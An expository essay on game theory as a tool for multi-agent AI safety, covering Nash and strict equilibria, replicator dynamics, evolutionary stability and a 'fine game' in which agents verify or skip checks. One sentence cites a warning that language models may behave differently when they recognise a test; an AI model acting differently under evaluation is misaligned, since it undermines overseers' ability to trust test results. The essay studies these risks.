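# Equilibrium Stability as a Design Target for Multi-Agent AI Safety

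## Games, equilibria and populations of AI agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Mathematicians developed most of it in the 1940s and 1950s, and economists and biologists later adopted it. AI safety researchers now apply it to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) act in a shared environment and adapt to one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that groups of such agents already do jobs such as trading assets and advising military commanders. They also point out that aligning each agent with the person or firm it works for does not prevent conflict when those people and firms want different things.

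A designer who cannot dictate what every agent does can still shape their incentives through rewards, penalties and the rules under which they interact. One natural aim is to make safe behaviour an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by deviating from it alone. The study of equilibrium stability distinguishes equilibria that collapse after a small disturbance from those that recover from large ones.

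### Players, payoffs and equilibria

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a strategic game by its players, the actions open to each player, and each player's preferences over combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. A strategy is a player's rule for picking an action, and the simplest rule is to always take the same action.

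A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any alternative, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash introduced the idea in his 1950 doctoral thesis.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each stay quiet or inform on the other. In Osborne's version, the payoffs are 2 each if both stay quiet and 1 each if both inform, while a lone informer gets 3 and the quiet suspect gets 0. Informing is the best response to either choice, so the only equilibrium has both suspects informing, although both would prefer mutual silence. They could reach mutual silence only by switching together, and the definition of equilibrium covers only deviations by one player at a time.

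A Nash equilibrium also allows ties, where a player has another action that would give it the same payoff. A strict equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which any player that deviates alone does strictly worse.

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. In Matching Pennies, two people each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. If both players randomise, each showing heads half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A strategy that assigns probabilities to actions is a mixed strategy, and a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player randomises is a mixed equilibrium. A player has reason to randomise only between actions that earn the same on average, and so is indifferent between them. In *The Work of John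 Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi remarks that the player therefore has infinitely many other best replies, which makes the equilibrium potentially unstable.

A mixed strategy can describe either a single agent that randomises each time it plays or a population in which a fixed share of members always show heads and the rest always show tails. In the population, the only randomness is in which members are matched to play. Osborne's *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) treats the two interpretations as equivalent, since an opponent drawn at random from the population shows heads with the same probability as the single agent.

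The population picture goes back to Nash's thesis, which calls it the "mass-action" interpretation. Nash supposed that participants need not know the structure of the game or be able to reason through it. They only gather experience of how well each action does. If the share of the population taking each action is stable, and participants use only the actions that do best against those shares, then the shares form an equilibrium. Nash never published this part of the thesis, and according to Kuhn and colleagues it remained largely unknown for decades. The interpretation suits software well because a developer can run a very large number of copies of one trained model. But the argument assumes that the shares have already settled, and does not show that they will settle or which equilibrium they will reach if the game has several.

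Random matching is also an assumption. In Osborne's idealised setting, a player faces ever-changing opponents, does not tailor its action to its current opponent, and does not expect that action to affect how others treat it later. All of these conditions can fail when AI agents keep records of past partners. The agents are then playing a repeated game, which has many more strategies and usually more equilibria.

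### How AI agents come to change their behaviour

The population picture is useful only if behaviour responds to payoffs. The behaviour of AI agents does so in several ways, which differ in speed and in who changes the behaviour.

A developer can retrain the model on reward, adjusting its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its responses) to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This training, called reinforcement learning, may itself be a game. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models, describes a framework that splits one model into a proposer, a solver and a judge and improves it by reinforcement learning. But retraining is slow and expensive. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) rules out retraining after every session because of its cost, and adds that fine-tuning on a few recent interactions tends to erode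 a model's general abilities.

Agents can also change while their weights stay fixed, by rewriting their harness, which consists of the standing instructions, memory, skill library and control code around the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for letting agents direct their own updating, describes an agent's behaviour as the product of its weights and a stored collection of tools, code and memories. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* gives examples including negotiating agents that refine their prompts based on the results of past negotiations, and agents in simulated courtrooms that build up a memory of statutes, experience and precedents by arguing against each other. Such edits may not improve the agent. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) measures the ability to write updates separately from the ability to benefit from them, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly reported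 a single combined gain.

Copying is a third route. Agents can share what they have learned, and an operator can give the instructions of last month's best-performing agent to all the others. Finally, users can switch from one model to another, which changes the mix of agents in use without changing any individual agent. Such switching mattered more than self-editing in 2025, because *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) found that most agent systems still ran on hand-made configurations that stayed fixed after release. Hammond and colleagues list selection by the people who deploy and use agents among the factors that can produce undesirable behaviour, but they discuss it in general terms and give no figures for how fast users switch.

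These routes may respond to different payoffs. Retraining depends on the reward signal, copying on whatever score the copier looks at, and switching on what users like. A penalty charged to an operator but left out of the training reward gives the operator a reason to change models, but has no direct effect on what training reinforces. So for a population of AI agents, "payoff" has to mean the quantity that drives the change in behaviour.

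### The fine game

A small game is enough to compare the kinds of stability. Two agents work on a shared result. Each can verify it (Safe) or skip the check (Unsafe), and an agent that skips pays a fine f. The table gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Partner is Safe | Partner is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2 − f | 1 − f |

These numbers could describe a case where the result is worth 1 to each agent if neither checks it, 2 if one does and 4 if both do, and where checking lowers the checker's own payoff by 2. If both check, each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If only one checks, it gets 2 − 2 = 0, while the other gets 2 minus the fine.

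The labels have a precedent in a model that Han (2023) summarises in *Evolutionary game theory*, in which AI developers race for a prize. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which has a cost, or UNSAFE, which has none and advances it s times as fast. It can also choose to play SAFE only as long as its rivals have done so. Han and co-workers found that when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), unsafe development spreads even though safe development is better for the population as a whole. If UNSAFE makes a developer one and a half times as fast, this range is about 33% to 78%. The fine game has no race, its players are the agents themselves, and the designer sets a single parameter.

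Suppose now that agents meet at random in a large population and that a share p of them is Safe. A Safe agent meets another Safe agent with probability p and earns 2, and otherwise earns 0. Its expected payoff is

2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p.

An Unsafe agent expects

(2 − f)p + (1 − f)(1 − p) = p + 1 − f.

Safe has the higher payoff exactly when 2p > p + 1 − f, which simplifies to p > 1 − f. With a fine of 0.3, checking is the better choice if more than 70% of the other agents check. Below 70%, it is the worse choice with or without the fine.

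With no fine (f = 0), all-Safe is already a Nash equilibrium, because an agent earns 2 whether it stays Safe or alone switches to Unsafe. A designer who wanted only that would not need a fine. But the equilibrium is not strict, and the threshold at f = 0 is p > 1, which no population can satisfy. If even 1% of agents skip the check, Safe earns 1.98 and Unsafe earns 1.99. All-Unsafe is a strict equilibrium, since an agent that alone starts checking drops from 1 to 0.

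Any fine f between 0 and 1 makes all-Safe a strict equilibrium as well, because a lone deviator now earns 2 − f instead of 2. But all-Unsafe also stays strict, because 1 − f is still more than 0, and there is a mixed equilibrium at p = 1 − f, where both actions earn the same. Safe becomes the best response to every strategy only when the fine exceeds 1.

For fines between 0 and 1, the outcomes rank in the same order as in a variant of the Stag Hunt that Osborne uses to model the security dilemma between two countries. Each country prefers to refrain from arming if the other refrains, and to arm if the other arms. Osborne's payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for arming alone, 1 for mutual arming and 0 for restraint against an armed rival, which puts the threshold at one half. In the game with fines, the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 while the ranking stays the same. So the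 ranking determines which pure strategies are equilibria, but the share of agents that must be safe before safety is the better choice depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

### The replicator equation

The threshold shows which behaviour pays better at a given moment. To follow a population over time one needs a rule for how the shares respond, and the standard one is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. It makes the share of a behaviour grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Write S for the expected payoff to Safe, U for the expected payoff to Unsafe and A for the average, pS + (1 − p)U. Then the rate at which p changes is

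dp/dt = p(S − A) = p(1 − p)(S − U).

In the fine game S − U is p − (1 − f), so

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(p − 1 + f).

If f is again 0.3 and the safe share p is 0.8, Safe earns 1.6 and Unsafe earns 1.5, so p rises at a rate of 0.016. If p is 0.6, Safe earns 1.2 and Unsafe earns 1.3, so p falls at a rate of 0.024. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a version that also divides by average fitness, which must then be positive. This changes how fast p moves but not its direction.

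The replicator equation can describe imitation as well as birth and death. Suppose each agent occasionally picks another at random, compares their latest payoffs and, if the other did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule produces the replicator dynamics. The factor p(1 − p) appears because copying changes the shares only when a Safe agent and an Unsafe one are compared, and such pairs are most common when the population is evenly split. Operators who copy successful agents, or users who drift towards better-performing models, may behave roughly like this, but retraining and self-editing need not follow the same rule.

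One difference is that copying cannot introduce a behaviour that nobody uses. With a fine of 1.2, agents in an all-Unsafe population each lose 0.2. An agent that started checking would get 0, but there is no Safe agent to copy, so the population stays where it is. The economist Jörgen Weibull drew this distinction in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded. Under pure imitation, a population can stand still without being at a Nash equilibrium, whereas under rules that let agents try unused actions with above-average payoffs, every resting point is a Nash equilibrium. An agent that experiments during training would therefore escape from all-Unsafe here.

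The equation also shows that the mixed equilibrium is a threshold. The safe share p rises towards all-Safe if it starts above the threshold and falls towards all-Unsafe if it starts below. Raising the fine from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4, so the population can reach all-Safe from a smaller initial share of safe agents. Reading the mixed equilibrium as a forecast of how many agents will be safe would wrongly suggest that heavier fines make a population less careful.

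Is it enough for a designer to make safe behaviour a Nash equilibrium among AI agents, or must safe behaviour also resist invasion by other behaviours, survive mistakes, and be a state that agents reach by learning? Game theorists have proposed several requirements stronger than Nash equilibrium, including evolutionary stability, stochastic stability and trembling-hand perfection, and a separate literature studies which states learning agents end up in.

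## Is it enough to make safe behaviour an equilibrium?

If safe behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by being the only one to behave unsafely. The objection to stopping there is that this guarantee covers too little. It applies only when all the agents already behave safely, and unsafe behaviour may also be an equilibrium in the same system. It also doesn't stop an agent from drifting into unsafe behaviour when the change leaves its payoff the same, or several agents from changing together.

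### How agents reach an equilibrium

The definition of Nash equilibrium compares payoffs at one set of strategies, without specifying where agents start or how they learn. Hammond and colleagues consider this static notion too limited for agents that adapt to one another, and prefer to treat the agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how strategies change over time. An equilibrium is a point where strategies do not change, but agents may circle around it or never come near it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard equilibrium concepts for leaving out how learning moves agents from one state to the next.

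Auctions show that this gap can matter. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder can't do better than to bid their true valuation, whatever the others bid. Truthful bidding is therefore an unusually robust equilibrium. Yet Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Paes Leme and colleagues in which automated bidding agents can fail to settle on bidding their true values, and the auction loses the property that justified its design.

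According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), economists often say that players will eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. This claim about learning needs a learning rule to support it, but seven decades of research have produced no rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The paper also proves that computationally efficient rules with certain properties cannot do so, unless complexity classes that theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

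Kang (2026) offers a more hopeful result in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. The paper models AI agents as posterior samplers. Roughly, each agent keeps a set of beliefs about what the others are doing, draws one possibility in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts on it. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, even if they start without knowing the payoffs and see only their own noisy results. If real agents reason this way, they will also approach an equilibrium, but infinitely repeated games have many equilibria, and the proof does not show that the agents will approach a safe one.

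### The folk theorem

The folk theorem describes how many equilibria there are in games that the same players repeat with no fixed last round. A player's minmax payoff is the most it can earn in a round when the others do all they can to hold it down. Any combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce can be reached in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each player gets more than its minmax payoff and cares enough about future rounds.

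In the fine game, for example, a fine of 1.2 makes checking the better choice in any single round, whatever the partner does. Two agents that both check get 2 each, and two that both skip get −0.2 each. If only one skips, it gets 0.8 and its partner gets 0. The minmax payoff is 0, because an agent whose partner always skips can do no better than check. We assume a 90% chance of another round after each one.

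Checking in every round is an equilibrium, and each agent then expects 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. But the agents could also take turns at skipping, each threatening to skip every check from then on if the other breaks the rota. An agent whose turn it is to skip expects

0.8/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.2

from keeping to the rota. If it checks instead, it gets 2 now and at best 0 in every later round. An agent whose turn it is to check has no reason to deviate either, since skipping would cost it 0.2 and bring on the same punishment. So the rota is an equilibrium too. One of the two checks is missing in every round, both agents earn about a fifth of what they could, and neither can improve matters alone.

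The threat in this example would also hurt the agent that carries it out, so it may be hard to believe. But requiring threats to be credible helps little. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that in two-player games the same range of payoffs remains possible even when every threat must be worth carrying out. A better objection is that the theorem only proves that such equilibria exist, and agents may never find one as unusual as a rota for skipping checks. Still, when agents meet repeatedly and remember, proving that safe behaviour is an equilibrium does little to distinguish it from unsafe behaviour.

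### Which equilibrium agents end up in

Agents that all want the same thing can still fail to coordinate when there are several equilibria. Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models that choose how a car should respond to an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each convention works if everyone follows it. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old and the set-up forced the clash, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often agents would fail in practice. But the experiment does show that two agents can each follow a sound equilibrium strategy and fail because the strategies belong to different equilibria.

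Learning does not reliably select the best equilibrium either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a cooperative game with one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 3. Agents that learn independently and keep experimenting settle on the one worth 3, because a partner's mistake lowers the payoff less there. More data or a larger network does not change this. To reach the better equilibrium, the agents need a deliberate bias, such as optimistic initial estimates of each action's payoff.

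Slight errors in estimating payoffs may also change which equilibrium an algorithm picks. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes this problem in Nash-Q, which computes an equilibrium at each step from estimated payoffs. The paper's convergence proof relies on a fixed rule for choosing among equilibria. *DICE* (2026), which studies teams of language-model agents, likewise treats the number of equilibria as the core obstacle, because a designer who has proved that equilibria exist still doesn't know which one the agents will learn.

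### An AI race with two strict equilibria

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a situation where both safe and unsafe behaviour can be equilibria. Pairs of participants played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

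The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, and companies that tied split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk r, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose first that a company can only be always Safe or always Unsafe. The table gives its expected total.

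| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − r) | 68(1 − r) |

The 59, for example, is half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 unit each. Always Safe is the strict best reply to itself when 59 exceeds 121.6(1 − r), that is, when r is above about 0.515. Always Unsafe is the strict best reply to itself when 68(1 − r) exceeds 5.4, that is, when r is below about 0.921. When r is between those values, both are strict equilibria, as in the fine game with a fine between 0 and 1.

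The table also gives the share of rivals that must be Safe before a company facing a random rival does better by being Safe itself. That share is about 68% when the maximum risk is 60%, and about 3% when it is 90%. Safety is a strict equilibrium at both risk levels, but at 60% far more rivals must already be Safe for a company to benefit from joining them.

The participants did not respond to this difference. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that the higher risk would make people choose more safely, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common, at 64.0%,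 in the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later.

The main positive finding, from exploratory analysis, is that the rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. In a model without interactions between the predictors, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had done so. The researchers caution that this association may not be causal. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, those further behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models.

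If people react to their rivals, the two-strategy table leaves out strategies that matter. Fernández Domingos and Han added two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always Safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against an always-safe rival, a company that opens with Unsafe and then copies finishes half a step ahead in every race and takes the whole prize at little risk. A designer who compared only the two simple strategies would have certified a safe equilibrium that fails once this strategy is added.

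In the larger game, the only equilibria at 10% and 60% involve starting with Unsafe and staying there, while the only one at 90% is to open with Safe and then copy. Players at equilibrium would be almost entirely unsafe at 60% and entirely safe at 90%, but real participants were at about 56% in both. The researchers' evolutionary model matched the data best when it assumed that players respond only weakly to payoffs. Each person played a single short race and had little time to learn, so the experiment is a poor test of where experienced players would end up, but it does show how far behaviour can be from any equilibrium before players gain that experience.

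### Ties and joint changes

The equilibrium at 90% is also vulnerable to drift. A company that opens with Safe and then copies its rival earns 59 against another of the same kind. A company that always plays Safe earns the same against a copier, because it never gives the copier a reason to retaliate. The payoffs therefore don't prevent a population of copiers from gradually becoming unconditionally safe. Once enough have changed, opening with Unsafe becomes profitable, because it earns about 97 against an unconditionally safe rival under the experiment's payoff rules.

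Such ties are hard to avoid in a repeated game. Safety often depends on what agents would do if someone misbehaved, and as long as nobody does, an agent that is no longer willing to retaliate earns exactly as much as one that still is. In AI agents, a routine update could cause this change without anyone intending it. Evolutionary stability is the test for whether a safe strategy resists a rare alternative, including one that ties with it.

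Nash equilibrium also covers only one agent deviating at a time. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar underlying models, which would give them shared flaws. Suppose every agent in the fine game is Safe, the fine is 0.3, and one model runs 40% of the agents. If an update makes all its copies skip the check, the safe share falls to 60%, below the threshold of 70%. Each copy now earns 1.3 instead of 2, but skipping has become the better choice for every agent, which a single agent deviating alone could not have caused.

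### A moving target

So far the payoffs have stayed fixed while the agents changed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that an equilibrium is "itself a moving target" because deploying a capable AI system changes the game. People alter their habits in response, institutions rewrite their rules, and other AI systems retrain.

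They therefore define cooperation as the process by which a society repeatedly reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones as conditions change. The process need not settle at any particular equilibrium, and it may include competition if that leads to better outcomes. So an agent can do exactly what its designers specified and still help move the system into a worse state.

Trivedi and colleagues measure this danger as the welfare of the equilibrium a system leaves minus the welfare of the one it enters, and call the difference equilibrium selection risk. In the fine game with a fine of 0.3, two safe agents earn 4 in total and two unsafe agents earn 1.4, so a collapse from all-Safe to all-Unsafe lowers welfare by 2.6. Raising the fine to 0.6 makes the collapse less likely but increases the welfare loss to 3.2, if fines count as lost welfare.

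The position paper has no experiments of its own. Its evidence comes from cases such as online advertising, where platforms have repeatedly changed their auction rules in response to automated bidders. One of its formal results is that better performance in training can mean worse performance after deployment. But the result assumes that other actors' responses harm the deployed system enough to outweigh the improvement, so how often it applies is an empirical question.

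The argument applies to evolutionary stability and the other stronger requirements as well as to Nash equilibrium. All of these are properties of a given game, so a designer has to check them again if the payoffs change. Hammond and colleagues also note that it is contentious to describe agents as "selecting" equilibria at all. Agents may simply follow their training, with the outcome depending on where they began.

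### The case for settling for equilibrium

The best defence of Nash equilibrium is that it is easy to check and that failing the check is informative. If safe behaviour is not an equilibrium, some agent gains by leaving it, and training or copying that rewards gains will tend to move agents away from it. In the fine game the check is a single comparison, 2 against 2 − f, whereas finding out which starting points lead to all-Safe requires knowing how the agents learn. The check is still useful if the designer later wants a stronger condition, since evolutionary stability and trembling-hand perfection both imply Nash equilibrium. Its main limit, as the race experiment shows, is that it covers only the alternative strategies the designer has listed.

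Developers can also choose where a system starts. A firm that runs every agent in a warehouse can launch them all as Safe, and if that is a strict equilibrium, they will stay Safe unless something pushes the safe share below the threshold. This works well in closed systems, but in an open market no single developer sets the starting point, and newcomers arrive with habits learned elsewhere. Testing newcomers in simple games first may not help much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that language models react strongly to how a game is framed, have probably been trained on the classic games, and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

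In the fine game, an agent's announcement that it will play Safe gives its partner no information, because the agent would announce Safe whatever it planned to do. Even an agent that plans to skip the check earns more if its partner checks, so it wants its partner to expect safe behaviour. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a game with the same ranking of payoffs. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents share a goal, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, because nobody has a reason to lie, but the interests of agents in the fine game overlap only in part. The partner could rely on an announcement that the agent cannot go back on, such as publishing code that it must run.

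A strict equilibrium removes ties, and even a tiny fine creates one in the one-round fine game. But a fine of 0.01 leaves the threshold at 99%. In repeated games, equilibria usually can't be strict, because two strategies that differ only in their response to something that never happens must have the same payoff.

A designer may be able to meet stronger requirements than equilibrium, despite the results on learning rules that cannot find Nash equilibria. Those results concern rules that must work in every game, but a designer needs only one game that works and can choose it with learning in mind. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives a 1965 condition, due to J. B. Rosen, under which a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and agents that adjust their strategies in small steps towards higher payoffs converge to it.

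In the one-round fine game, an expected fine above 1 makes all-Safe the only equilibrium. But if inspectors catch only one skipped check in ten, the actual fine must be above 10, which is five times what an agent earns when both partners check. A designer who cannot impose a fine that high is left with two strict equilibria and has to work out how large a disturbance the safe one can withstand.

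## Resistance to rare invaders: evolutionarily stable strategies

The smallest disturbance a designer might worry about is the arrival of a few agents that behave differently from the rest. John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test for resistance to such newcomers in a 1973 paper on animal conflict. In their setting, a strategy is an inherited way of behaving, its payoff is reproductive success, and the newcomers are mutants. Among AI agents, the newcomers could be copies with a revised prompt or a new model that a few users are trying out.

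### The two conditions

Write u(x, y) for the payoff to an agent that plays x against a partner that plays y. A strategy s* is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if it meets two conditions against every other strategy s, including mixed ones:

- **Equilibrium:** u(s*, s*) ≥ u(s, s*).
- **Tie-break:** if u(s*, s*) = u(s, s*), then u(s*, s) > u(s, s).

While invaders are rare, agents almost always meet partners that play s*. An invader that earns less than s* in those meetings dies out. If it earns exactly the same, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with invaders, and s* resists invasion only if it earns more against an invader than invaders earn against each other.

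*Methodology in Biological Game Theory* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2013) gives an equivalent definition in terms of population shares, under which s* is an ESS if it earns more than the invaders whenever their share ε is small enough. In the fine game, Safe earns more than the invaders while ε is below f, so a fine of 0.1 protects an all-Safe population against any invasion smaller than 10% of the population. But the definition doesn't set a minimum invasion size that a strategy must withstand, so even a tiny fine makes Safe an ESS.

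If all agents playing the same strategy is a strict equilibrium, that strategy is an ESS, because no other strategy does as well against it and the tie-break condition never applies. Every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium, because the definition of an ESS includes the equilibrium condition. Neither statement holds in reverse. With no fine, all-Safe is a Nash equilibrium but Safe is not an ESS, because Unsafe does as well as Safe against a Safe partner and better against an Unsafe one.

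*The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Conitzer, 2018) uses the Hawk-Dove game to illustrate an ESS that is not strict. Two animals contest a resource, and each can fight (Hawk) or give way (Dove). The table gives the payoff to the animal choosing the row.

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1 | 0 |
| Hawk | 2 | −1 |

The only symmetric equilibrium is to play each action half the time. Every strategy, including the mixture itself, earns 1/2 against this mixture. But against an invader that plays Dove with probability d, the mixture earns 2(d − 1/2)² more than the invader earns against itself. This difference is positive unless d is 1/2, so the mixture is an ESS.

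The mixed equilibrium of the fine game fails the same test. With a fine of 0.3, agents at this equilibrium play Safe 70% of the time. An agent playing this mix earns 1.91 against a Safe partner, while a Safe agent earns 2 against the same partner, so a few extra Safe agents would spread.

The definition assumes that both players have the same role, but many multi-agent systems have distinct roles, such as an agent that writes code and another that reviews it. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, cite a 1980 result by the economist Reinhard Selten for this case. If each player is equally likely to be assigned either role and can tell which one it has, the evolutionarily stable strategies correspond exactly to the strict equilibria of the original game. A designer of such a system can therefore look for strict equilibria directly.

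### Slow erosion without a fine

With no fine, all-Safe fails the test, but the failure may take a long time to show. Let q be the unsafe share, 1 − p. At f = 0 the replicator equation becomes

dq/dt = q²(1 − q).

Skipping the check pays better than checking only when the partner also skips, which is why q enters squared. When 1% of agents skip, their share grows by only about 1% of itself per unit of time. (A unit is the time in which a behaviour that keeps earning 1 more than the average would grow by a factor of about 2.7.) The time for the unsafe share to rise from q₀ to q₁ is

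1/q₀ − 1/q₁ + ln[q₁(1 − q₀) / (q₀(1 − q₁))].

| Safe share falls from | to | Time units |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 902 |
| 99% | 90% | 92 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 3 |

If 99% of agents check at the start, about 98% still check after 50 units of time. About 53 units after that, half the agents will be skipping the check, but a team that watched only the first 50 units would probably call the population stable. Random variation makes the early trend even harder to see, because in a population of 1,000 the unsafe group starts at ten agents and takes about ten units to gain one more.

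A fine of 0.1 reverses the trend near all-Safe, and the unsafe share falls from 1% to 0.1% in about 24 units. But the basin of attraction of all-Safe contains only the states above 90% safe. A population that starts at 89% safe drops to 50% in about 26 units, compared with 9 without the fine, so below the threshold the fine only delays the collapse.

Passive monitoring is therefore a poor way to tell an ESS from a slowly eroding equilibrium. A developer could instead add a small group of unsafe agents to a test population and see whether their share shrinks. Repeating this with larger groups would show roughly where the threshold lies.

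### What the test implies about dynamics

Although the ESS conditions involve only payoffs, Hofbauer and colleagues (1979) proved that every ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, which means that populations starting close enough to it stay close and converge to it. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker had proved this a year earlier under an extra technical condition. When an ESS uses every available action, populations converge to it from a much wider range of starting points. In Hawk-Dove, for example, any population that contains both Hawks and Doves ends up evenly split.

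The converse fails, because some asymptotically stable states are not evolutionarily stable. In the fine game, as in any game with two actions, the two properties coincide, but three actions are enough to separate them. Take a game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

If a third of the population plays each action, all three earn 2/3. This mixture is not an ESS, because it earns −4/3 against A, while A earns 0 against itself. A few extra A-players spread at first, but they lower the payoff to B more than to A or C, and A gets its best payoff from meeting B. As B declines, A loses its advantage, and the population spirals back to equal thirds. The ESS test does not account for this change in the rest of the population, because it compares the invader with a fixed mixture. A mixed population that fails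 the test may therefore still be stable.

### Games with no ESS

Some games have no ESS. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. This mixture earns 0 against every strategy, and every strategy earns 0 against itself, so the mixture fails the tie-break condition. Maynard Smith knew of no realistic case without an ESS, but Huttegger and Zollman point out that biologists have since found Rock-Paper-Scissors structures in the mating behaviour of side-blotched lizards and in toxin production by bacteria.

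The mixture is still neutrally stable, which is a weaker property than evolutionary stability. A strategy is neutrally stable if it meets the same two conditions with ≥ in place of > in the tie-break. Rare invaders then gain no advantage over it, but they may persist. Under the replicator dynamics, populations that start near a neutrally stable strategy stay near it but do not necessarily return to it. Safe is not even neutrally stable when there is no fine.

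*A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) studies another weakening, due to Josef Hofbauer. A Nash equilibrium is "learnable" if it is asymptotically stable under at least one rule that always moves the population towards higher expected payoffs, except at equilibria, where the rule leaves it unchanged. All but exceptional games have a learnable equilibrium, and the condition eliminates roughly half of all equilibria. In the fine game with a fine between 0 and 1, it eliminates the mixed equilibrium and keeps both all-Safe and all-Unsafe. Learnability is a weak guarantee for a designer, because the agents may not follow the rule that makes the equilibrium stable.

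### Repeated games and indirect invasion

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the most troublesome case for AI agents. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments for the game. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod's analysis indicated that reciprocal strategies like this were evolutionarily stable. But Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy can be. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, still credits Axelrod with showing that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable.

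Tit-for-tat fails because a strategy that always cooperates ties with it, just as an always-safe company tied with the copying one in the AI race. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show how drift between the two lets defectors in. They use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects, with a 75% chance of another round. Averaged over rounds, a strategy that always defects earns

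0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75

against tit-for-tat, well below the 3 that cooperators earn. Against unconditional cooperators it earns 4. If they make up a share c of the population and tit-for-tat the rest, a rare defector earns 1.75 + 2.25c, which exceeds 3 once c passes 5/9, or about 56%. Defectors can't invade tit-for-tat directly, but they can once enough of the population has drifted into unconditional cooperation.

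Van Veelen calls this sequence an indirect invasion. Tit-for-tat is neutrally stable with these payoffs, so neutral stability does not rule out indirect invasion. García and van Veelen proved in earlier work that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be indirectly invaded when future rounds matter enough.

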